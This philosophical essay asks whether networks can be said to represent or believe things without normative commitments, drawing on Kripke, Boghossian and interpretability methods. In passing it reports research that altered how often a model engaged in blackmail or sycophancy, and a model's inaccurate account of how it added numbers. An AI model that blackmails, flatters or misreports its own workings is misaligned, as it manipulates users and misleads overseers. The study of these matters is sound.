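# Can mental content be ascribed to neural networks without normative commitments?

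## What is claimed when a network is said to represent or believe something?

Mental content is what a thought, belief or perception is about, or what it represents as being the case. The belief that Paris is in France has the content that Paris is in France, and because of this content it can be true or false. How a physical thing such as a brain comes to have states with content is an old problem in the philosophy of mind, and it now arises for machines as well. Researchers who study artificial neural networks say that a network "represents" horses or "believes" that Paris is in France, based on its behaviour and on measurements of its internals.

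Many philosophers think that saying a network represents or believes something does more than describe the network, though it looks like a plain description. On their view, called normativism about content, saying what a state is about includes saying something about how someone ought to use it, or about what someone ought not to believe, and no measurement of a network can establish what anyone ought to do or believe. If normativism is right, a researcher could know every number inside a network, and its whole training history, and still be unable to settle what any of its states is about.

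### Two examples

Suppose a network receives photographs, and one of its internal states becomes active whenever there is a horse in the picture. A researcher labels the state "horse". If the label is right, the state works as a predicate (a word or internal state that classifies things), and its extension (the set of things it is true of) is all horses. Now suppose the state also becomes active in response to a badly lit cow. Going by the label, the network has applied "horse" to something outside the extension, a mistake philosophers call misrepresentation. The state's correctness condition, which the network failed to meet, is that the thing in the picture is a horse.

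In the other example, the content is a whole sentence. A language model answers questions about French cities sensibly, and a researcher says it believes that Paris is in France. The correctness condition is that Paris is in France, so the belief is true if it is and false otherwise.

### What researchers measure

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce some measure of error. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a language model is a network that computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far. It writes by adding a probable one to the text and repeating the computation. Chatbots get further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of their answers.

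A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. These numbers are unlabeled, so to find out whether they carry information about something, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should continue with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The researcher collects sentences whose subjects she knows to be singular or plural, trains the probe to predict which from the activations, and tests it on new sentences.

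A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that an interpreter links to a concept, as the researcher linked hers to horses. She can test the link by steering, which means changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as she would expect from the label. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who changed how often a model engaged in blackmail or sycophancy by intervening on its internal representations of emotion.

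### Information, representation, belief

Machine learning researchers often claim very little when they say that a network represents something. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a representation in the engineers' sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. *Use and usability* (2026), a joint review from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science by Baker, Lange and colleagues, describes an even weaker sense, in which a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents her excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight.

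Representation in this sense requires no "ought", but it also leaves no room for a state to be mistaken. Baker and colleagues imagine two people, one of whom wears prismatic glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for things on her right. Yet her visual states carry exactly as much information about where things are as the other person's, since flipping an image loses no information. So the amount of information cannot be what makes her states wrong. The disjunction problem creates the same difficulty for the horse state. That state carries information about horses, but it correlates even better with "horse, or cow in bad light", and if that were its content, it would never have been wrong.

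Philosophers therefore usually ask for more. Millière and Buckner require that the state carry the information, that the system use it in further processing, and that the state be capable of being incorrect. Landau and Keren accept the engineers' thin sense but object when people move from it to the thick one without noticing. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' (2024) proposal that large models of different kinds come to share internal structure because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs two models treat as similar. Such comparisons can show that the models are organised alike, but not what any state in either of them is about. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the related point that much research with probes,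 and with techniques for "editing" what a model represents, assumes that talk of representation is appropriate.

Believing something takes more than representing it. The content that Paris is in France can appear in a question, a hope or a story, but only someone who takes it to be true believes it. Finding that content in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model believes it. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein see strong reasons to think that language models have states that meet the main conditions for representation, but leave open whether these states are beliefs, partly because a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt. Friedman and Duede (2026) are more skeptical. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they think the methods that map feature directions and circuits onto beliefs and desires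 are too fragile for that purpose.

Whether a network represents or believes something should be distinguished from whether it is conscious and whether its outputs say anything. Belief, as most of this literature uses the word, does not require consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing beliefs and desires to language models if these are understood in undemanding terms, and advises more caution about consciousness. A sentence that a model generates is also distinct from the state that produced it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that generates "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. One could answer yes, because the words are English and have their usual meanings, and still doubt that the model believes Paris is the capital of France.

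### The argument

A naturalistic analysis of content explains it by way of causes, information, selection history or dispositions, and leaves no unexplained "ought" or "means" in the explanation. The argument against the possibility of such an analysis, put for networks, goes like this:

1. To ascribe a content to a state is to say when the state is correct.
2. To say when a state is correct is to say how someone ought to use it. One ought not to apply "horse" to a cow, and one ought not to believe or assert what is false.
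3. No natural facts about a network entail that anyone ought to do or believe anything.
4. So no natural facts about a network suffice for its having a content.

The modern debate goes back to Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, in which he required any fact that fixes a word's meaning to also settle how one ought to apply the word. Few people dispute Step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the dispute, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), treats it as close to a platitude that whatever has meaning has correctness conditions, though people disagree about whether truth or warranted assertion is the basic kind of correctness.

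The conclusion follows, provided that "entail" and "suffice" mean the same thing throughout. Write N for the natural facts about the network, C for the claim that one of its states means horse, and O for the "ought" that step 2 attaches to C. If N sufficed for C, it would also suffice for O, since C entails O, and step 3 rules that out. But if step 3 is only Hume's point that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is", then step 4 establishes only that nobody can deduce a network's contents from its activations by thinking about the concepts involved. The activations, the training history and the surroundings could still fix those contents, much as facts about molecules fix which liquids are water.

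For a stronger conclusion, step 3 would have to deny that natural facts even fix what people ought to do. This is much harder to believe, because two situations alike in every natural respect could then differ in what people ought to do in them. Most moral philosophers, naturalist or not, reject that. A defender can take a middle position, on which natural facts fix what people ought to do only with the help of some normative principle, and so do not explain it on their own. That is probably the best reading of the argument, but it needs a view about what explains what, which the four steps do not supply.

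The same gap appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the case against naturalism. The strong form is that every naturalistic account will get some extensions wrong, for instance by counting a cow as a horse. The weak form grants that an account might get every extension right, but holds that it would still leave out the normative side of correctness. The difference matters to anyone who works with probes. If only the weak claim holds, a researcher could use a naturalistic theory to identify accurately which state means horse, and the philosopher's objection would be that the theory is incomplete. The Encyclopedia concludes that normativists have not yet fully made their case against reductive naturalism.

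The argument relies on norms that follow from content. One ought to use a state in a certain way because it means horse. Some philosophers hold instead that norms determine content, so that a state means horse only because some rule for its use is already in force. On this view, step 4 follows more directly, provided that natural facts cannot put a rule in force.

### Three things "normative" may mean

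Most of the disagreement is about step 2, and a good part of it arises because people use the word "normative" to mean at least three different things.

It may mean a prescription, a claim that someone ought, ought not or may do or believe something. A prescription has to apply to someone. When a person calls a cow a horse, it applies to that person. With the horse state, it could apply to the network, the people who trained it or whoever relies on its output, and the four steps leave open which. Many also accept that one can only be obliged to do what one is able to do, and it is unclear what it would take for a network with fixed weights to be able to avoid entering its horse state in response to that cow.

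Normativity may also mean a standard of success, anything by which one can grade a state as better or worse. A kitchen scale that reads forty grams heavy is inaccurate even if its owner has never wanted to weigh anything and nobody has broken a rule. Millière and Buckner use "normativity" in this sense, for a representation's capacity to be correct or incorrect. They say that probing a state and intervening on it do not establish that capacity, and that a theory of what the state is *supposed* to track must supply it, typically from the history that selected the state. Training is such a history. They therefore agree with the normativist that the measurements alone are not enough, but what they add is another natural fact.

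Or the word may refer to a commitment of the person who ascribes the content. A researcher who labels the state "horse" must count its activity in response to the cow as an error. If she had labelled it "large four-legged animal", she would have had to count the same activity as a success. Consistency requires this of her even if the network itself is not bound by any norms.

### Ways out

Most naturalists deny step 2. David Papineau does so in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), where he argues that truth is a descriptive property, "like car-speed or celibacy". If people want truth, or morality favours it, then there are things they ought to believe, but these "oughts" come from the desire or from morality. On this view, saying that a network's state is false of the cow implies nothing about what anyone should do. Normativists reply that "correct" is always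 a normative word. Their opponents answer that it also has a purely classifying use, and that this is the use step 1 needs.

Others deny step 3 because they think some natural facts do carry norms, usually facts about function. Hearts are for pumping blood, and perhaps the horse state is for detecting horses, because training kept it for doing that. Ruth Millikan and others have spoken here of "biological norms". Papineau, who himself explains content by biological function, accepts the phrase only if it means that natural selection designed us to work in a certain way. He denies that such "norms" prescribe anything. Evolution may well have designed his knuckles for hitting people, he says, but it does not follow that he ought to hit anyone. He seems to be right. Function may well supply a standard of success, but if correctness involves only a standard, step 2 was false and there was no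 need to attack step 3. A bolder way to deny step 3 is to hold that natural facts settle moral questions too, which would make the "ought" in content no more mysterious than any other. Whether they do is the central dispute of metaethics, and the normativist's argument is at least as uncertain as the answer to that question.

One can also locate the norm in the person who ascribes the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of philosophers, including Allan Gibbard, who hold that a statement about what a word means is itself a prescription about how to use it. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter has to find a speaker largely rational and mostly right, and some readers take this requirement to be a norm. On such views, the facts about the network could all be natural facts, and the "ought" would come from the interpreter. But then "this state means horse" would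 no longer be purely a report of what the researcher has discovered in the network.

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and stop ascribing contents to networks, keeping "represents" only in the engineers' thin sense. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that a language model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, and that it has none of the right kind. That argument relies on something people have and language models supposedly lack, whereas the four steps don't identify any such difference. Steps 3 and 4 work just as well with "brain" in place of "network", since the firing of neurons entails an "ought" no more than activations do. Landau and Keren introduce the disjunction problem with the example of a brain whose "dog" activation is triggered by a horse in poor light.

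Someone who uses this argument to deny that networks have contents has to deny that people have them as well, or else identify some further fact about people that does bring norms with it, such as their following rules or belonging to a community that corrects them. One would then have to look for that further fact in a network, and a probe trained on pictures of horses is unlikely to detect it.

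## If a predicate means green, ought it to be applied only to green things?

Kripke's argument is about people before it is about machines, and it begins with a sum. Suppose you have never added any number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5. He accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers. His claim is that you never meant addition by "+", and have always used the sign for another function, which Kripke calls "quus":

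- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your earlier sums involved smaller numbers, for which addition and quus give the same results, so your past answers fit both functions. If you meant quus, you ought now to say 5.

This is absurd, as the sceptic admits, but if it is false then some fact about you must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic is asking what makes it the case that you meant addition, not how you know that you did. He lets you assume that your memory is perfect and your arithmetic sound. The answer has to show why you ought to say 125 now.

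You might reply that you learned a method for adding x and y, in which you count out x marbles, then y marbles, push the heaps together and count all the marbles. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles. He can ask the same about any rule you use to explain "count".

Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no facts about a speaker determine that they mean addition rather than quus. The second is that if no facts determine this, then it isn't true that they mean addition. The argument isn't limited to arithmetic, since a speaker's past uses of "green" also fit a word that applies to green things until the year 2100 and to blue things afterwards.

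Boghossian rejects the demand behind the second premise. He holds that a person's meaning addition is a basic fact, and that no deeper fact makes it so. Kripke calls this kind of answer desperate. It would not help anyone studying networks, because they would have no idea what to look for.

### Dispositions

A more promising answer appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, you would have said 125 if anyone had asked you earlier, and perhaps meaning addition consisted in having that disposition.

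This answer suits networks well. Suppose a network receives a photograph of a single object and outputs one of ten colour words. A researcher can run it on as many photographs as she likes, restoring it to exactly the same state before each one, so she can learn far more about its dispositions than anyone could about a person's. But none of Kripke's three objections to dispositions is that they are hard to discover.

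One problem with dispositions is that they are finite. Some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die, so you have no disposition to add them. Your dispositions therefore also fit "skaddition", which agrees with addition for all the numbers you could ever handle and gives 5 for the rest. Kripke argues that we can't rule out skaddition by appealing to what you would do with a bigger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what that is. You might go mad, for example. If we add the condition that you carry out your intention to add, we assume what we were trying to explain. An engineer can enlarge a network, but how the larger one adds will depend on how she trains it. If she trains it to add, she does so because she has already decided that the smaller one was adding.

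Kripke also objects that our dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If her dispositions fix what she means, she means some function other than addition and computes it correctly, so we can't say, as we would like to, that she means addition and gets it wrong. The disjunction problem is the same difficulty. If the colour network labels turquoise things "green" in warm light, perhaps the output means "green, or turquoise in warm light".

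Kripke's remaining complaint is that dispositions concern what you will say, whereas what you mean is supposed to settle what you should say. He thinks almost all his objections come down to this one. But we should distinguish it from the complaint about errors, as Fodor, Hattiangadi and others have insisted. A theory of meaning that leaves no room for mistakes is a bad theory whether or not anyone has a duty to avoid them.

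Solving the problem of error wouldn't answer the sceptic either. Suppose a naturalist proposes that a state means whatever triggers it in good light. The turquoise cases then count as errors, as we wanted. But the sceptic will ask why this is the right principle for getting from dispositions to meanings, when another would assign the state a stranger meaning from the same dispositions. It is also fair to ask this of researchers who label a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly, since they rely on a principle of this kind that they didn't get from the activations.

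Kripke uses an example to show that dispositions do not bring an "ought" with them. He imagines a sign, "\*", by which a speaker means nothing in particular. If determinism is true, there is still a definite answer the speaker would give to any question of the form "what is m \* n?", but no answer would be right or wrong. Liebesman, in *The Normativity of Meaning*, objects that determinism doesn't guarantee an answer, since the speaker might be disposed to say nothing. That objection has less force for a network. If the colour network had an eleventh output that nobody had trained, it would produce a definite number for every photograph, just as the "green" output does, and none of those numbers would be a mistake.

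So a complete table of inputs and outputs is not enough to determine correctness, but natural facts as a whole might still be. As Liebesman notes, the dispositionalist can say that the example leaves out some of the relevant dispositions. Training shaped the "green" output and people act on it, but neither is true of the spare output.

### What counts as a malfunction

One might hope to do better with a machine with the rule for addition built in. Kripke discussed this in a long footnote to his 1982 book and in a 1984 lecture against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, much as the steps of a program are. Burgess (2016) explains the lecture in *Kripke on Functionalism*, working from a transcript.

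No calculator will ever give the product of every pair of numbers, because real machines have limited storage and break. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the product when the inputs are smaller than N and gives zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever receive an input for which the two functions differ, so what makes it a multiplier rather than a nultiplier?

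Kripke's main objection to the natural answer, that the machine would always give the product if it never malfunctioned, is that malfunctioning is not a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on which program it is supposed to be running. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, gives the example of a stuck gear. Relative to some eccentric program, the gear ought to stick at that point, and a gear that kept turning would be faulty. We don't notice the problem with an ordinary calculator, because we know what its designers intended, but there would be no such intentions if the same object had fallen from the sky.

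A trained network lies somewhere between the two. Its developers designed the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody wrote a routine for addition or for telling green from blue. The developers wanted correct answers, which may be enough to make a wrong answer a failure by their standards. But they had no particular program in mind that someone could check the network's parts against. In *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) extends Kripke's argument to physical computers generally. He asks which user gets to stipulate what a given computer computes, but does not answer the question. It is hard to see who that would be for a language model that millions of people use for different purposes.

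Tucker (2018) holds in *Miscomputation* that a theory of computation must account for miscomputation, just as a theory of representation must account for misrepresentation. But Dewhurst (2020) holds in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that there are only hardware problems and programming errors. A network that runs flawlessly on working chips but gives the wrong sum does not fit easily into either category, unless "programming error" includes failures of training.

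Kripke's conclusion also depends on the assumption that only a designer can give a thing a purpose. Burgess accepts this even for the heart. He says that if nobody designed the heart, pumping blood is something it does but not its purpose. Anyone who thinks selection can give a part its function will disagree, and will look to a network's training for the purpose that its wiring alone doesn't provide.

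### Does it help to know how a network adds?

Some readers who commented on Feser's post thought Kripke was plainly wrong about machines. One wrote that inputs and outputs may be ambiguous but logic gates are not, and that anyone who understood the circuits could tell an adding machine from a quadding machine. Another replied with the example of a device that receives 0101 and 1010 and produces 1111. The device could be adding, since 5 + 10 = 15 in binary notation, or it could be comparing the inputs digit by digit and giving 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1.

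Looking at the rest of the circuit would decide between those two, but it would not show whether a high voltage stands for 1 or for 0. This matters because a gate that computes "or" under one convention computes "and" under the other. The convention is less open for a language model, since its inputs and outputs are numerals that people already use. But then which function it computes depends partly on those people and not only on its wiring.

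Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Some features track the approximate size of the sum. Others respond to the final digits, 6 and 9, and make a sum ending in 5 more likely. Together, these features produce the answer 95.

This partly answers the complaint about finitude. By Kripke's definition, 36 quus 59 is 5, so the answer 95 already counts against that function, and the sceptic has to choose a threshold higher than 57. If the network can handle numbers that large, it would need some component that responds to whether a number has reached the threshold. A researcher who had traced the whole mechanism and found no such component could predict the answers to sums nobody had tried, which she could not do from a list of past answers alone. She could not rule out skaddition in this way, because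 it differs from addition only for numbers the network can't process, and no component would be needed for those. One of Feser's commenters, a computer scientist, points out that the same is true of every real computer, since they all eventually run out of bits and therefore "quadd".

Knowing the mechanism helps less in deciding whether an answer is an error. Suppose the model is given 36 and 59 and answers 85 instead of 95, and the researcher finds that the features for approximate size were ten too low. She now knows what caused the answer, but she calls it an error because she takes the model to be adding. If the model were computing a function on which 36 and 59 make 85, those features would have done exactly what was needed. However, she may find that the features respond consistently to nearly every other pair of numbers, and that something unusual interfered this time. That is a reason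 to describe the model as adding, though the sceptic will say it is only a reason of convenience.

The mechanism explains why the model will output 95, but it doesn't address the objection that dispositions don't determine what you ought to say.

Burgess remarks that you can ask a person, but not a machine, whether they are multiplying or nultiplying. You can, however, ask a language model. When the Anthropic researchers asked theirs how it had worked out a sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they had found it using a different method internally. Even an accurate reply would not have settled the matter, because the sceptic would have asked what the model meant by "adding", just as he asks people.

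### From "correct" to "ought"

Kripke mostly takes it for granted that what you mean settles what you ought to say. Paul Boghossian argued for something like this in 1989, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "the simple argument". For any speaker S and any object x:

1. "Green" means green for S.
2. So it is correct for S to apply "green" to x if and only if x is green.
3. So S ought to apply "green" to x if and only if x is green.

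To apply a word, in this sense, is to assert that something is as the word describes. You apply "green" when you assert that a leaf is green, but not when you ask whether it is. The colour network comes close to doing this when it outputs "green" for a photograph, but a language model that writes "Is it green?" does not.

The step from 1 to 2 requires no agent. If "green" is the right interpretation of the network's output, that output is correct for photographs of green things and incorrect for other photographs. Similarly, a kitchen scale can be inaccurate without anyone having broken a rule.

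With 3 someone has to be under an obligation, and what the obligation is depends on where the "ought" goes:

- Narrow: if "green" means green for S, then S ought to apply it to x if and only if x is green.
- Intermediate: if "green" means green for S, then S ought to see to it that she applies it to x if and only if x is green.
- Wide: S ought to see to it that, if "green" means green for her, she applies it to x if and only if x is green.

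On the narrow reading, if a leaf is green, S ought to call it green. On the intermediate reading, S has a standing obligation to match her word to the colours of things. On the wide reading, she can meet her obligation either by calling the leaf green or by ceasing to mean green by "green".

The first two readings would oblige S to apply the word to every green thing. There are far too many for her to do that, so if "ought" implies "can", she has no such obligation. The wide reading avoids this problem because S can mean something else by the word. The colour network cannot change what its output means, but its developers could do so by retraining it, or a user could decide to read the output as a code. On the wide reading, the obligation would therefore fall more naturally on the developers or the user.

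Daniel Whiting proposed a weaker principle in 2007, that S ought to apply "green" to x *only if* x is green. This doesn't require S to apply "green" to every green thing. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi objected that it doesn't require S to do anything. If x is a green leaf, nothing follows about what S ought to do. If x is a red tomato, it follows only that S has no obligation to call it green. But people are often permitted to do things they have no obligation to do, so S could call the tomato green without doing anything she ought not to do.

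The objection works if the principle means that x must be green for S to have an obligation to apply the word. It does not seem to work if the "ought" covers the whole conditional, so that S ought to ensure that she applies the word only to green things. She then violates the principle as soon as she calls a red tomato green, and she can always comply by keeping quiet.

Whiting later replaced "ought" with "may", so that if "green" means green for S, she may apply it to x if and only if x is green. Because a permission doesn't require her to apply the word, she is free to ignore the leaf, and the number of leaves no longer matters. She still may not call the tomato green.

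Both of these versions assume that S can decline to apply a predicate. The colour network can't, because it outputs one of its ten words whatever the photograph shows. If it has no word for magenta, every output it can give for a photograph of something magenta is incorrect. If "ought" implies "can", the network has not done anything it ought not to have done. Perhaps its designer has, since she could have added "none of these" as an output. Language models can decline to answer or say that they are unsure, but that alone does not make them the kind of thing that can have obligations.

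People also sometimes ought to say false things. Liebesman imagines a villain who will commit genocide unless I call Fluffy the cat a dog. Whiting accepts that I should. He thinks the obligation to use words correctly holds only other things being equal, and that more important obligations can override it. Hattiangadi replies that such an obligation should at least still hold when I merely don't feel like complying. If neither I nor my audience cares whether I speak the truth, she thinks the obligation is gone. Whiting thinks that speaking falsely would still violate it, though only trivially.

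Claudine Verheggen is unconvinced that a predicate meaning green ought to be applied only to green things, because someone who deliberately misapplies a word is relying on what it means. A language model might call a red tomato green because a user has asked it to play a game of wrong answers. The answer is wrong, as the game requires, only if "green" still means green, so it is hard to say what semantic rule the model has broken.

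### Does "correct" prescribe anything?

The more basic objection is that line 3 does not follow from line 2 on any of these readings. Fodor, Dretske, Horwich, Hattiangadi, and Glüer and Wikforss all hold, in one form or another, that "correct" in line 2 merely sorts uses of a word into two kinds, such as true and false. Calling a red tomato green is then a false use of "green", but this leaves open whether anyone ought to avoid false uses.

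Sorting things can lead to an "ought" when there is also a norm, which was Papineau's point about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* extend this point to any sorting, even of objects into chairs and non-chairs. Hattiangadi compares meaning with the weather. Perhaps I ought to carry an umbrella when it rains, but a theory of rain doesn't have to explain why, since the "ought" depends on my wanting to stay dry.

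Suppose someone writing a multiple-choice quiz builds a version of the colour network to supply the wrong answers. When shown a tomato, it outputs "green". The quiz's readers take "green" to mean green, so the output is incorrect, but the network ought to produce it because the quiz-writer wants wrong answers. For someone sorting fruit, the network ought to give correct outputs, because that serves the sorter's aims. In both cases, the same facts about meaning determine which outputs are true.

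Verheggen thinks that this makes the connection between meaning and "ought" too much like the one between rain and umbrellas. What I mean always has consequences for how I should speak if I want to say any particular thing, much as anyone who wants to castle in chess must move the king and a rook in a certain way. This connection is closer than the one between rain and umbrellas, but the "ought" still depends on wanting to say something, and the colour network's outputs can be true or false even if it wants nothing.

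Both sides have appealed to ordinary usage to settle whether "correct" is always normative. Glüer and Wikforss point out that dictionaries list both normative and non-normative senses. Whiting has a better argument that "correct" is always normative. Suppose Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet, and that she also correctly applied "red" to a red object. It seems to follow that she behaved correctly twice. If so, "correctly" must mean the same thing both times, and it is clearly normative in the case of the wallet.

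Liebesman describes a way of accepting this inference without accepting Whiting's conclusion. Correctness might be a general property with several specific forms, as colour is, and only some of those forms might be normative. The word "correct" would still have one meaning. A burglar who enters the right code has entered it correctly, but few people would conclude that he ought to have done so, or even that he was allowed to. Whiting would probably find some such "ought" in the background. Liebesman is right that the two sides need an independent test for normativity, and he suggests asking whether correctness creates the same difficulty for naturalists as an undisputed "ought" does. It doesn't seem to in the case of the colour network, because once we know that the output means green, we can tell that the output is incorrect just by looking at the tomato.

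A subtler defence of the simple argument uses Gideon Rosen's distinction between being correct and having the feature that *makes* a thing correct. Playing certain notes in a certain order makes a pianist's performance of the Moonlight Sonata correct. To call the performance correct is to say something more, namely that it has whatever feature performances of that piece ought to have. Normativists can then grant that "green" being true of the leaf is an ordinary, non-normative fact. They can say that this fact makes it correct to call the leaf green, and that the correctness is normative.

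Glüer and Wikforss answer, in the Encyclopedia and elsewhere, that the distinction does not settle the dispute. We can say that a performance has the feature that counts as correct for that piece and still ask whether the pianist ought to play it that way, since she might be improvising or parodying the piece. So "correct" in Rosen's sense also has a normative and a non-normative use, and normativists still need to show that semantics requires the normative one.

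Normativists have a harder task here than it may appear, because a use of "green" is correct in the normative sense exactly when it is true. An engineer who wants to know how often the colour network is right compares its outputs with the colours of the objects, and gets the same score whether by "right" she means normatively correct or just true. If the normativist has already granted that being true of something is a non-normative relation, it is unclear what a theory of meaning that uses only that relation leaves out.

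Boghossian gave up the claim about words, writing in 2003 that the linguistic version of the thesis "has no plausibility whatever", though he suggested in 2008 that meaning may be normative in some sense after all. In 2003 he still defended the version about mental content. A person can say something false as a joke, as a lie, or to save people from a villain, but it is much less clear that she can believe something false without having gone wrong.

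## Does a belief or an assertion carry an obligation not to be false?

George Mallory disappeared high on Everest in 1924, and nobody knows whether he got to the top. Suppose someone called Ebenezer believes that he did. Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, uses this example to argue that if Mallory never reached the summit, Ebenezer ought not to believe that he did, whatever Ebenezer wants and even if his evidence is good. Philosophers call a principle of this kind a truth norm. For any person S and any proposition p, it has a strong and a weak form:

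- Strong: S ought to believe that p if and only if p.
- Weak: S ought to believe that p only if p.

### What the norm would require

The strong form obliges Ebenezer to believe every truth, including exactly how many people were in Parma at six this morning. A speaker could escape a similar demand about the word "green" by ceasing to mean green by it. Bykvist and Hattiangadi point out that Ebenezer has no such escape, since there are many truths he can neither make false nor bring himself to believe. Boghossian therefore gives up the strong form. He says that "ought" implies "can" but "correct" does not, so it would be correct to believe the exact number, though nobody is obliged to.

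Taken literally, the weak form forbids nothing, which is also the defect of Whiting's "only if" principle for words. His remedy is the same too: Ebenezer *may* believe that p if and only if p. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) finds this version coherent but denies that any such norm is in force. Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that it is too weak to explain the other norms of belief, such as the norm of following the evidence. They seem to be right. Someone who believed nothing would comply with it fully, so it can't explain why strong evidence should ever oblige anyone to form a belief, which is one of the things Boghossian wanted a truth norm to explain.

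Glüer and Wikforss raise a different objection, that a truth norm cannot guide anyone. To find out whether he may believe that Mallory reached the summit, Ebenezer has to decide whether Mallory reached it, and by then he has already formed his belief. Whichever way he decides, he will think his belief complies with the norm. Papineau answers that the guidance can be indirect. For example, if Ebenezer wants to avoid false beliefs, he has reason to believe only what experts tell him, and he can check whether his informants are experts before he forms a view about Mallory.

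This objection is weaker when someone else knows the correct answers. A developer who trains a network on labelled photographs can compare its outputs with the labels and adjust its weights without the network having to consult a norm. But in that case the norm guides the developer rather than the network.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

One might keep the strong form as an ideal that no human could reach but some come closer to than others. Carr argues in *Should You Believe the Truth?* that nobody can state this ideal without absurd results, because some truths are about our own beliefs. Suppose it rained in Parma yesterday and Ebenezer doesn't believe that it did. If he ought to believe every truth about the world as it is, he ought to believe both that it rained and that he doesn't believe it rained. But if he had both beliefs, the second would be false, so he would have to break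 the norm to follow it.

Two problems arise if the ideal is instead omniscience, so that Ebenezer's beliefs should match the world as it would be if he had them. In any such world he would rightly believe that he was omniscient, so he ought to believe this now, when it is false. The worse problem is that he could be omniscient in a world without cats, where he would not believe that there are cats. The norm would therefore not require him to believe that there are cats, although there are.

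The natural repair is to consider only worlds in which Ebenezer is omniscient and everything else stays the same, as far as his omniscience allows. Carr's counterexample is the sentence "Either you are omniscient or Hillary Clinton is the US president". It is false of Ebenezer and doesn't imply that he isn't omniscient, so on this proposal it has to stay false. But it is true in every world where he is omniscient, so no world meets both conditions. On the standard logic of "ought", people ought to do whatever they do in every ideal world. If there are no ideal worlds, then trivially Ebenezer ought to do everything, including believe all and only falsehoods.

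A norm that only prohibits false belief avoids the problem about the rain, because Ebenezer can comply by having no opinion. But Carr also rejects much weaker norms, and thinks they could not serve as the ideal that epistemologists were looking for. We can't dismiss these cases as mere puzzles either, because many ordinary beliefs about ourselves are partly beliefs about our beliefs. For example, whether someone is secretive or generous depends partly on what they believe.

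### From belief to content

Even if there is a workable norm against false belief, Boghossian still has to show that this norm is part of what belief is and that we can learn something about content from it.

Boghossian treats an "ought" as part of what belief is if nobody could understand a statement that someone believes something without understanding that its truth implies the "ought". He chose this definition to avoid Gibbard's objection that if a fact were normative whenever it implied an "ought" or a "may", all facts would be normative, because every fact implies that one may believe it. On Boghossian's definition, the fact that Mallory reached the summit is not normative, since someone could understand it without having the concept of permission. But he thinks that nobody understands the statement that Ebenezer believes Mallory reached the summit unless they understand that Ebenezer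 ought to believe this only if it is true.

This test sets a demanding standard for understanding what "believes" means. Suppose a researcher says that a language model believes Paris is in France, but denies that this implies anything about what the model ought to believe. By this test, she hasn't understood her own statement. Papineau denies that such an implication holds for people, and he does not seem confused about what "believes" means.

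The connection between belief and content is even harder to establish, as Boghossian recognises, because beliefs are not the only states that have contents. Ebenezer might want Gore to be the next president. His desire will be satisfied if and only if Gore becomes president, but it doesn't follow that he ought, or ought not, to want this. If he merely entertains the thought, he has no obligation either. So the norm appears to come from belief and not from content.

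Boghossian suggests that content might still be normative if we can understand it only through its role in belief. He argues that we can't understand desire without understanding belief, because nobody can want something to happen while believing that it already has. We can understand belief without understanding desire, since we can imagine a creature that has beliefs but wants nothing. Being glad or angry that Clinton won also involves believing that he won. Boghossian is less sure that merely entertaining a thought depends on belief in this way, and he leaves the question open until someone has examined the remaining attitudes.

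The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that children acquire the concept of desire before the concept of belief. It also questions whether understanding what a content is requires understanding what it is to take any attitude towards one.

Even if Boghossian is right about how we understand desire, his conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Nobody can understand the word "bachelor" without understanding marriage, which involves obligations, but calling a man a bachelor doesn't imply that he has any. Similarly, we might need the concept of belief to understand the statement that Ebenezer is entertaining a thought about Gore, but that statement might imply nothing about what he ought to do. If so, it isn't normative by Boghossian's own definition.

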